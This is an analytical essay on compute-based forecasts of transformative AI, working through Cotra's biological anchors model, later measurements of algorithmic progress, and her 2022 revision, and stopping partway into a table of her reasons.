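# When should compute-based forecasts of transformative AI be revised?

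## What is a compute-based forecast, and what can change it?

To make a compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence, a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with a stated level of capability, then works out in which year somebody will be able to pay for it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication on a chip. The largest training runs of 2020 took about 10^23 FLOPs.

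These forecasts estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that affects the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a more precise definition in an interview with Daniel Filan. Economic growth would have to be about ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half. A program that passed every professional exam but left growth at three percent a year would not qualify.

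The compute requirement is the training computation that would suffice for TAI with the methods of a stated year. The year matters because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, a lab with 100 times the hardware of 2020 and methods ten times as efficient has 1,000 times the effective compute. A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress by lowering the requirement each year, or by holding it fixed and letting effective compute rise. Both methods give the same date, but using them together would count the same progress twice.

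### The 2020 report, step by step

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if copies of it ran everywhere, and she used that year as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI. She told Filan that this year could be too late, because several specialised models might together transform the economy sooner, or too early, because a lack of training data and environments might delay TAI after the computation had become affordable.

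Nobody has trained such a model, so Cotra based the compute requirement on the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. Cotra raised this figure tenfold for a transformative model because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's (one of her examples is cameras compared with eyes). She thought this outweighed the fact that the model need not do everything a brain does.

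That is the compute needed to run the system. Forecasters in the 1990s, including Ray Kurzweil, mostly dated human-level AI by when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, and they predicted dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra added the compute needed to find the program through training. She made six guesses at this amount, called the biological anchors, and reserved some probability for the case that all six are too low. The weights below are hers; the medians come partly from her and partly from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

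| Anchor | Assumed cost of training | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
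| Long horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of operations. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. The median in the table is much higher because Cotra again allowed for the inefficiency of human designs. For evolution, she estimated that all the animals alive at an average moment together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second. Over 1.2 billion years, or 3.8 × 10^16 seconds, that comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

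The three horizon anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and is about 3 × 10^14. The bracket gives the number of training signals the network needs, which grows a little more slowly than the parameter count (α is about 0.8). H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time the model must run to get one useful signal. A language model gets a signal after every word. A program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before a win or loss gives it a signal. An animal under natural selection gets one signal in a lifetime. The requirement is proportional to H, and Cotra thought every value from one second to several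 years plausible, which made H her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but reduces the number of parameters.

Cotra then adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built TAI. A training run of 10^23 FLOP cost only about $1 million, so if that were enough, some company would presumably have built TAI already. She therefore set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements, but saw no such argument for reducing it above 10^27. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

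The weights are judgements. Cotra told Filan that they were the most subjective part of the exercise and that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. Weighting all the anchors equally would have left the median about the same but changed the probability for the first five or ten years considerably. The final distribution of requirements spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

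Supply is simpler. As Epoch AI lists the assumptions, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of one percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. (Cotra had spent the least time on this last rate, and it later proved much too low.)

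For example, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020, and this requirement halves every two years, so by 2040 it has halved ten times to about 3 × 10^31. Cotra assumes that a developer in 2025 spends $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the next fifteen years, the price of compute halves six times, which multiplies supply by 64, and spending doubles seven and a half times, which multiplies it by about 180. Supply in 2040 is then 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about a sixth of the requirement, and it catches up two or three years later. The limits on spending and algorithmic gains start to apply at about that time, which is one reason the median for the whole mixture of anchors is later.

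The full model repeats this for every requirement in the distribution. It gives TAI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. If the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor, the model predicts no TAI this century. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarized the result as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

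She had also run the model with inputs that she considered conservative and aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and a 2% probability of TAI by 2036, while the aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040 and a 45% probability. The same model could therefore produce medians fifty years apart from inputs that she did not consider absurd.

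### The crossing date by hand

Much of the later argument needs only a simplified version of the model:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing / log10(yearly growth factor)

The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap remaining in 2020 at twelve orders of magnitude, which would run from 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor. According to the post, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and later data showed growth of 10.7x a year.

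| Yearly growth | log10 | Wait for 12 orders of magnitude | Date from 2020 | Cost of a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 0.556 | 21.6 years | about 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7x | 1.029 | 11.7 years | about 2032 | 1.0 year |

The change in the growth rate moves the date by ten years, while a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves it by one or two. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute over the anchors matters rather little by comparison. That holds for a factor of ten, but the medium-horizon and evolution anchors differ by six and a half orders of magnitude, which moves the date by nearly twelve years at the slower growth rate and more than six at the faster. Someone who thinks only the evolution anchor is realistic therefore disagrees substantially with Cotra about dates.

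The formula takes one requirement and returns one date. Cotra had a spread of requirements, and therefore a spread of dates. The single date of 2042 doesn't show how likely 2030 or 2080 is.

The formula also assumes that growth stays constant. At a steady 3.6x a year, even the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor would come within reach in about 32 years, around 2052. That is the median of Cotra's whole mixture, even though evolution is the anchor that requires the most compute. The discrepancy arises because growth slows in Cotra's model. The rates that Epoch AI lists for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute grows by only 2.4x to 2.6x a year, so 3.6x presumably includes the fast build-up that Cotra expected before then. Growth slows further once spending reaches its ceiling. Falling hardware prices alone take more than eight years to deliver a factor of ten, so an error in the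 requirement that shifts the forecast by two years early on can shift it by several times that later. The simplified formula shows which input matters and by how much, but it is a poor substitute for the model when the wait is long.

### Model output and overall forecast

A model's output is the date or distribution it produces. The overall forecast is what the forecaster believes after weighing that output against everything else they know. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two separately.

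Cotra later wrote that the results of her 2020 model had been roughly close to her all-things-considered probabilities, since other ways of looking at the question did not point strongly to different ones. But she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model itself might be wrong. According to Epoch AI, she also argued in the report that the model gives too much probability to early dates, when unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress, and too little to late ones, by which time researchers will probably have found other routes. Those two corrections would make the distribution narrower, and it isn't obvious how she weighed them against model uncertainty. This is typical, as forecasters seldom write down the step from a model's output to their overall forecast as arithmetic.

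Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* starts from the same output but reaches a different forecast. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of the method. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build TAI by one giant run of trial and error, and he accepted that computation is probably not the only obstacle. He still found the report useful for ruling things out. On its projections, developers would be "swimming in compute" by 2060, and he would be mildly surprised if forty years had not been enough to solve the remaining problems. He would normally take mild surprise to imply a 60–65% chance of TAI by 2060, but he lowered this to 50% because he thought that so large a claim carries a burden of proof. He also gave at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, compared with the model's 78% for 2100.

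When a forecaster's date changes, readers therefore need to know whether it was the model's output or the forecaster's overall forecast. The model's output changes only when somebody changes an input or the model's structure. An overall forecast can change even if the model doesn't, because the forecaster trusts the model less or gives more weight to something outside it. The median of 2040 that Cotra announced in 2022 was an overall forecast.

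### How evidence moves a probability

The standard rule for revising a belief is easiest to state in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. When an observation comes in, the forecaster asks how probable it was if the claim is true and how probable it was if the claim is false. The ratio between these is the likelihood ratio, and

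new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Cotra offered her deduction for cheap training runs as a loose approximation to this kind of update, where the observation is that nobody had built TAI by 2020. Since the deduction removed 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, the observation was about 0.7 times as likely under that anchor as under one that the deduction left alone. A forecaster who started with 10% on the lifetime anchor would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 0.7 and end at about 7%. (Elsewhere in the report, Cotra calls the same update almost a factor of two, which would give about 5%.) An observation that is equally likely under two anchors has a ratio of one and should not shift probability between them, however impressive it is.

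It also follows that a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she is to end up at each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives 15% to TAI by 2036 and is waiting for a test result. A strong result has a probability of 60% if TAI is coming by 2036 and 20% if it isn't, so her overall probability of seeing one is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 26%. If the result is strong, the likelihood ratio is 3 and she moves up to 34.6%. If it isn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and she moves down to 8.1%. The weighted average is 0.26 × 34.6% + 0.74 × 8.1% = 15%, the probability she started with.

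This always happens, whatever the numbers. Write T for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T given E) + P(not E) × P(T given not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, so the expected revision is zero. If she expects next year's news, on balance, to push her towards earlier dates, she should move her forecast earlier now.

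This rule applies to the average revision, so the two directions need not be equally likely. In the example, the forecaster will probably revise down a little, with a smaller chance of revising up a lot. The rule also applies to the probability of a fixed claim, not to median dates. Someone who gives 51% to 2030 and 49% to 2100 has a median of 2030. Once she learns the truth, her median will be one year or the other, and the average weighted by her current probabilities is about 2064. A series of medians that all move the same way therefore does not by itself show that a forecaster is incoherent, though it is a fair reason to ask what she expected.

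### Four ways for a published date to change

The simplest case is new evidence, meaning an event or measurement that the forecaster could not have taken into account before. Five more years of data on spending and chip prices are an example, and the odds rule applies to them.

A forecaster may also revise a forecast because she finds a mistake, such as a spreadsheet error or a misread study, even though nothing new has happened in the world. Correcting a mistake can move the forecast date as far as any discovery. The zero-expectation rule still applies, since a forecaster who knew which way her undiscovered errors skewed the date could already adjust for them. In practice, corrections can be hard to distinguish from new evidence. Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and whether a higher rate later on counts as new evidence or a correction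 depends on how much she could have known in 2020.

A date can also move because the question has changed. Cotra forecast tenfold faster growth, whereas Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of her report for lay readers, describes AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Astral Codex Ten treats the report's median as a date for artificial general intelligence and compares it with current estimates for artificial general intelligence. These milestones may arrive close together or many years apart, so a 2050 forecast for one and a 2030 forecast for another doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind. No rule of probability constrains such a move, because the two dates are forecasts of different events.

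The remaining possibility is motivated adjustment, a change that the forecaster makes, knowingly or not, because she prefers the date it gives. She may want a date that sounds respectable, or one alarming enough to get attention. The expected revision is then not zero, because anyone who knows the preferred answer can predict the direction of the revision before any evidence comes in.

Like any forecast that relies on so many judgements, the 2020 report left room for someone to choose inputs that produced a date they wanted, at least within the range of defensible medians, 2040 to 2090. This doesn't show that Cotra did so. She thought, for example, that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways, which would lower the evolution anchor. She left the anchor where it was, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere, and openly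 called the choice "an easy fudge". She also published the model with its settings, so that readers who doubted her choices could put in their own.

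## When do better measurements of the inputs justify a revision?

The growth rates are the easiest inputs of Cotra's forecast to check, because anyone can compare them with what happened after 2020. Astral Codex Ten did so in February 2026, setting the rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson had used beside later measurements by Epoch AI. (Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in 2023 that also allows for AI systems speeding up AI research.)

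| Input | Forecast growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | close to the data | included in the 3.6x below |
| Computation per dollar | close to the data | included in the 3.6x below |
| Length of training runs | left out | included in the 3.6x below |
| Physical compute, the product of these three | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
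| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is the forecasters' total of 3.6x divided by their 1.3x for algorithms. They did well on spending and prices, which they estimated before most of the data-centre boom. They didn't account for labs training their largest models for longer and longer. If their rates for spending and prices were exactly right, that omission explains the whole gap between 2.8x and 3.6x.

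The error in algorithmic progress was much larger. It accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured on a log scale because the rates multiply. Correcting this input alone raises total growth to 8.3x a year. At that rate, the simplified formula gives a wait of 13.1 years for the twelve orders of magnitude missing in 2020, compared with 21.6 years at the original rates and 11.7 at the fully corrected ones. Astral Codex Ten is therefore right that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the corrected one.

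### What the new data did to Davidson's model

The comparison draws on John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rerun moved the forecast arrival of artificial general intelligence to 2030, "which matches the current vibes". However, only one of the two changes Crox made was a better measurement of growth.

Davidson's original settings gave full automation of the economy around 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved this to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, that lowers the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, which on its own moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows to different degrees, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with a mean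 of 2030. So the measured growth rates alone move the forecast about six years earlier in Davidson's model. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% assumption, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data.

Even the six years involve some judgement. Davidson's model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs (researchers and the computation they use for experiments), so the rate can't be set directly. To get the measured 3x, Crox raised the growth of these inputs from roughly 18% a year to 140%, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3, but nobody had measured growth of 140%. If part of the 3x came from something other than growth in these inputs, the model matches today's rate for the wrong reason and may project future rates badly.

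Crox also gives different totals from Astral Codex Ten, about 2.5x a year rather than 3.6x in the original model, and 12x rather than 10.7x in the data. The measured totals differ only slightly. Both include 3x for algorithms, and the difference comes from physical compute, which Crox puts at about 4x a year. That difference amounts to about half a year in the simplified formula.

The totals for the old forecasts differ more. Crox's 2.5x comes from the default settings of Davidson's model, in which the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for training grows 55%, and the world economy grows 3%. These multiply to 1.9x, and slow progress in software and hardware brings the total to about 2.5x. That matches Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, while the 3.6x probably includes her faster early build-up. The choice of total changes the estimate of how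 wrong the forecasts were. At 2.5x the wait is 30 years, so the correction is 19 years with Crox's pair, compared with 10 years with the other pair.

### Where the 1.3x came from

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the FLOPs each one needed. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, which means that the compute required halved every 16 months, or that efficiency grew about 1.7x a year. The trend is based on only six networks and depends somewhat on when training stops. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the gain would have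 been 30x.

Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years for most anchors, or 1.3x to 1.4x a year. She argued that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody can yet optimise the cost of training a transformative model. Progress towards one would have to come indirectly, and might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She also had another researcher's summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would adjust the other way. (Some critics suspect that social pressure played a part too.)

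But Hernandez and Brown, her main source, thought that their figure probably understated progress on the most important capabilities. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in machine translation had fallen 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They also pointed out that their method misses the gain made when a capability first appears. For example, scaling up an older game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Because the translation figure compares an older system with a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), it didn't show that a rate of 4x a year would last. But it did show in 2020 that rates far above 1.7x a year were possible.

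Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the gap to task difficulty, arguing that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Hernandez and Brown's data support this only weakly. When they raised the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. The large differences they found were between fields.

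The simplified formula shows how much of the error came from Cotra's adjustment and how much from the data. In the table, physical compute grows at the forecasters' 2.8x, and only the algorithmic rate changes.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Wait for 12 orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, after Cotra's adjustment | 3.6x | 21.6 years | about 2042 |
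| 1.7x, as Hernandez and Brown measured | 4.7x | 18.0 years | about 2038 |
| 2.2x, adjusted equally far the other way | 6.0x | 15.4 years | about 2035 |
| 3.0x, as in Epoch AI's data | 8.3x | 13.1 years | about 2033 |

Removing the adjustment takes 3.6 years off the forecast, and then replacing image data with language data takes off another 4.9. The split depends on the order, since a year's growth matters less when growth is already fast. Replacing the data first takes off 6.7 years, and removing the adjustment then takes off only 1.8. In either order, the image data distorted the forecast more than the adjustment did.

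If Cotra had rounded up instead of down by the same factor, the date in the table would be 2035, two years later than the date based on the rate in Epoch AI's data. The table therefore doesn't support the claim by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that rounding up would still have given a date that was far too late.

But the table leaves out the limits that Cotra placed on algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a total gain of about three orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2100. If the compute requirement halves every two years, algorithmic progress reaches this limit around 2040, and supply reaches the reduced requirement of 3 × 10^31 FLOP around 2043. If it halves every 16 months, progress reaches the limit by about 2033, but supply still doesn't reach the requirement until around 2043. The same happens at 3x a year. If the limit is strict, correcting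 the rate doesn't move the date for this anchor. For the short-horizon anchor, which has a limit of two orders of magnitude, the correction brings the date forward by less than two years. So Alexander's claim holds in Cotra's own model, but because of these limits rather than because the AlexNet figure was so low.

However, someone who accepts the new measurement can hardly keep the old ceiling on algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have improved 1,000-fold by 2026, which is the full improvement Cotra allowed for the rest of the century.

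### What the later estimates measure

The 3x is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated it by fitting a statistical model to data on 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. The statistical model uses a network's size, training data and date to estimate how well the network predicts text. Any improvement that size and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. In a survey of such estimates, Epoch AI reports that the 95% interval with updated data is 1.5x to 64x a year.

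The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. If the labs with the most computation also have the best methods, the effects of computation and methods are hard to separate. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. But a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two co-authors was also 3x, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

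A newer method measures performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, so no single test covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never run on the same tests. Its main estimate is 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across model families. A simpler regression on the same data gives 20x.

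The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less training computation, and measures the slope. Epoch AI's survey lists the median of the paper's estimates as 16x a year, with an overall guess of 20x and an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The estimates are very noisy because each slope relies on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

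Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and says the guess might change from day to day. This figure covers all training, including the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Most of the other estimates capture post-training poorly, because labs publish little about how much computation they use for it. The gains from post-training may be large. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem to have improved results by as much as using about ten times more pre-training computation would have.

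### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All these estimates express algorithmic progress as a rate per year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the gains depend on the amount of computation instead. They defined the gain f(C) so that the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method's performance with C FLOP. If f is the same at every C, an improvement discovered on a small model reduces the compute needed by the same factor on a large one.

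In one study, researchers began by removing recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than 2x. The individual gains from an LSTM, the dominant type of language network before the transformer, to a modern transformer multiply to 21.7x, but the combined gain was 7.9x.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352x efficiency gain from the switch to the transformer. The Chinchilla correction, a 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain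 since 2012 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, whereas earlier work had estimated a total of 22,000x for the same period. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20x.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a scaled-down GPT-2. Improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x, while those that need large scale, chiefly the transformer, gave 10x to 50x or more.

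The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation, so a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total a lot. They also left out post-training and ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI adds that models have improved over the last year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

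The next table converts the estimates into dates with the simplified formula, this time with physical compute growing at the measured 3.6x.

| Estimate | Compares | Gain per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers of equal accuracy | 1.7x | 15.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs and transformers, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | 13.7 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, after allowing for size and data | 3x | 11.6 years |
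| Ho and colleagues | Scores on linked benchmarks | 6x | 9.0 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10x | 7.7 years |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Later models that match earlier ones | 16x (median) | 6.8 years |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than eight years apart, nearly as much as the correction from 3.6x to 10.7x shifts the forecast. Some growth rates also conflict with the assumed requirement of 10^35 FLOP. If effective compute had grown since 2020 at 50x a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would have increased by twelve orders of magnitude by early 2025, but no AI was transforming the economy then.

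### Which rate the forecast needs

Cotra stated her compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods, for a capability that no AI had reached. She therefore needed to know how quickly better methods since 2020 reduce the compute needed to reach a new level of capability for the first time, and none of these estimates measures exactly that.

Catch-up progress is a poor substitute because it includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its parent model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation, but only because BERT had already been trained. The first lab to build a transformative model will have no larger model to copy. But if Hernandez and Brown are right that there are large gains behind any new capability, measuring progress only at capability levels already reached misses part of it.

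The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient as those. The comparison with ordinary transformers is closer to the right one for a forecast that starts in 2020, since researchers already had the transformer by then. Dividing the 3,360x gain by the 352x from the switch to transformers leaves less than 10x for everything else.

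*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post whose author disclaims expertise, arrives at a similar figure. It estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. That matches Cotra's rate, but her requirement falls whenever developers need fewer FLOPs for any reason, and better data is a main one. The post also examines nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. It roughly splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running the hardware more efficiently and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP count, together by 40x, or 1.7x a year.

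These low figures mostly leave out post-training, and the high ones mostly include distillation. A comparison by Epoch AI falls in between. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. That range seems reasonable for the forecast, though one could argue for 10x if post-training has been as productive as it looks. With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, a rate of 2x gives 2034 and a rate of 5x gives about 2030. The measurements therefore justify moving the date from 2042 to 2034 or earlier, provided the compute requirement hasn't changed.

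### How the same gain gets counted twice

An analyst who counts the same gain as both physical compute and algorithmic progress will overestimate effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how this can happen. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their capacity. It buys many more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may well call this a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but an outside analyst who assumed 60% utilization for the new chips has already counted the gain as physical compute. Similar double counting happens when a new chip handles less precise arithmetic faster and engineers adapt the training to it, because the saving already appears in the chip's price per FLOP.

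According to the post, such gains may explain part of the 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that algorithms were improving about 4x a year. At that rate they would improve by a factor of 16,000 over seven years, which the post describes as implausible for networks that are still transformers. This explanation is conjecture about how Amodei counted, and he may have included data and other improvements that belong in the total.

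Distillation causes a related error. Analysts usually count the computation used to train the small model but ignore what went into the large model it learned from, so the small model looks more efficient than it is.

Gains that depend on scale are harder to deal with. Suppose that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because labs train larger models. An analyst who tracks algorithmic progress over time would see a gain of about 40% a year, although nobody has invented a better algorithm. If the forecast's compute requirement already assumes transformers, the forecast should not include that 40%.

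Even where an algorithmic gain belongs in the effective compute total, it won't continue at the same rate once physical compute growth slows. In the extreme case, algorithms improve 3x a year entirely because physical compute grows 3.6x a year. If spending stops rising and only hardware prices improve, physical compute grows about 1.3x a year on Cotra's assumptions. Algorithmic progress then also falls to about 1.3x a year, and effective compute takes 4.5 years to grow tenfold. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress at 3x would expect that growth in 1.7 years. The two views give nearly the same forecast for the next few years, while labs keep scaling up.

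### Single values and sensitivity analysis

Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement spanned 22 orders of magnitude, but she used a single rate of algorithmic improvement within each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose criticism Astral Codex Ten quotes, concluded that the model was overconfident because it treated compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the complicated model depended on just one or two inputs. He mainly criticized the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but added that readers should also distrust the algorithmic forecast, since Cotra said she had spent the least time on it.

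A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the forecast date changes. In the simplified formula, raising the compute requirement tenfold delays the date by 1.8 years. Doubling the algorithmic rate from 1.3x to 2.6x brings it forward by 7.6 years, as much as lowering the requirement by about four orders of magnitude.

A distribution over growth rates would also have kept some probability on early dates. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given 50% to Cotra's 1.3x a year, 30% to the 1.7x of the image classifiers and 20% to the 4x seen in translation. The weights are invented, but all three rates were available at the time. With twelve orders of magnitude to go and physical compute growing at 2.8x a year, these rates give dates of about 2042, 2038 and 2031. She would have put a 20% chance on TAI by the early 2030s, whereas with 1.3x alone she would have put none on any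 date before 2042.

Cotra's full model puts ceilings on algorithmic progress, so varying only the rate of progress would not have shown how much the rate matters. A forecaster who set the rate to 3x a year and left the ceilings in place would have seen the medium-horizon date stay at about 2043, and might reasonably have concluded that the rate didn't matter.

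## When may the estimated compute requirement be changed?

In August 2022, two years after finishing her report, Cotra moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. The reasons she ranked highest were reasons to lower the estimated compute requirement. None of her reasons was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved most wrong.

| TAI by | 2020 | 2022 | Odds multiplied by |
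|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |

The 8% is the output of the 2020 model. Cotra worked out the ratio for 2036 herself. The odds of TAI by then rose from 0.15/0.85 (0.176) to 0.35/0.65 (0.538), a factor of 3.05. She took this to mean that everything she had observed or thought through since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

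Nearly all of the revision concerns the years before 2036. If TAI hadn't arrived by 2036, its chance of arriving by 2050 was 35/85, or 41%, on Cotra's 2020 figures and 25/65, or 38%, on her 2022 figures. Several commenters found it odd that her 2022 forecast added almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then only 1 point a year. Cotra answered that spending can't keep growing quickly once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars, so the yearly chance should fall if the boom fails to produce TAI. One commenter replied that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would start right around 2040. Cotra also conceded that her 10% for TAI by 2026 looked a bit high. The factor of 3.05 is therefore rough, because the percentages behind it are rough.

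### Cotra's reasons, in order

Cotra listed the reasons for earlier dates roughly by importance, and she thought them much stronger than her reasons for later ones.

| Reason | Moves the date | What it changes | Kind of change |
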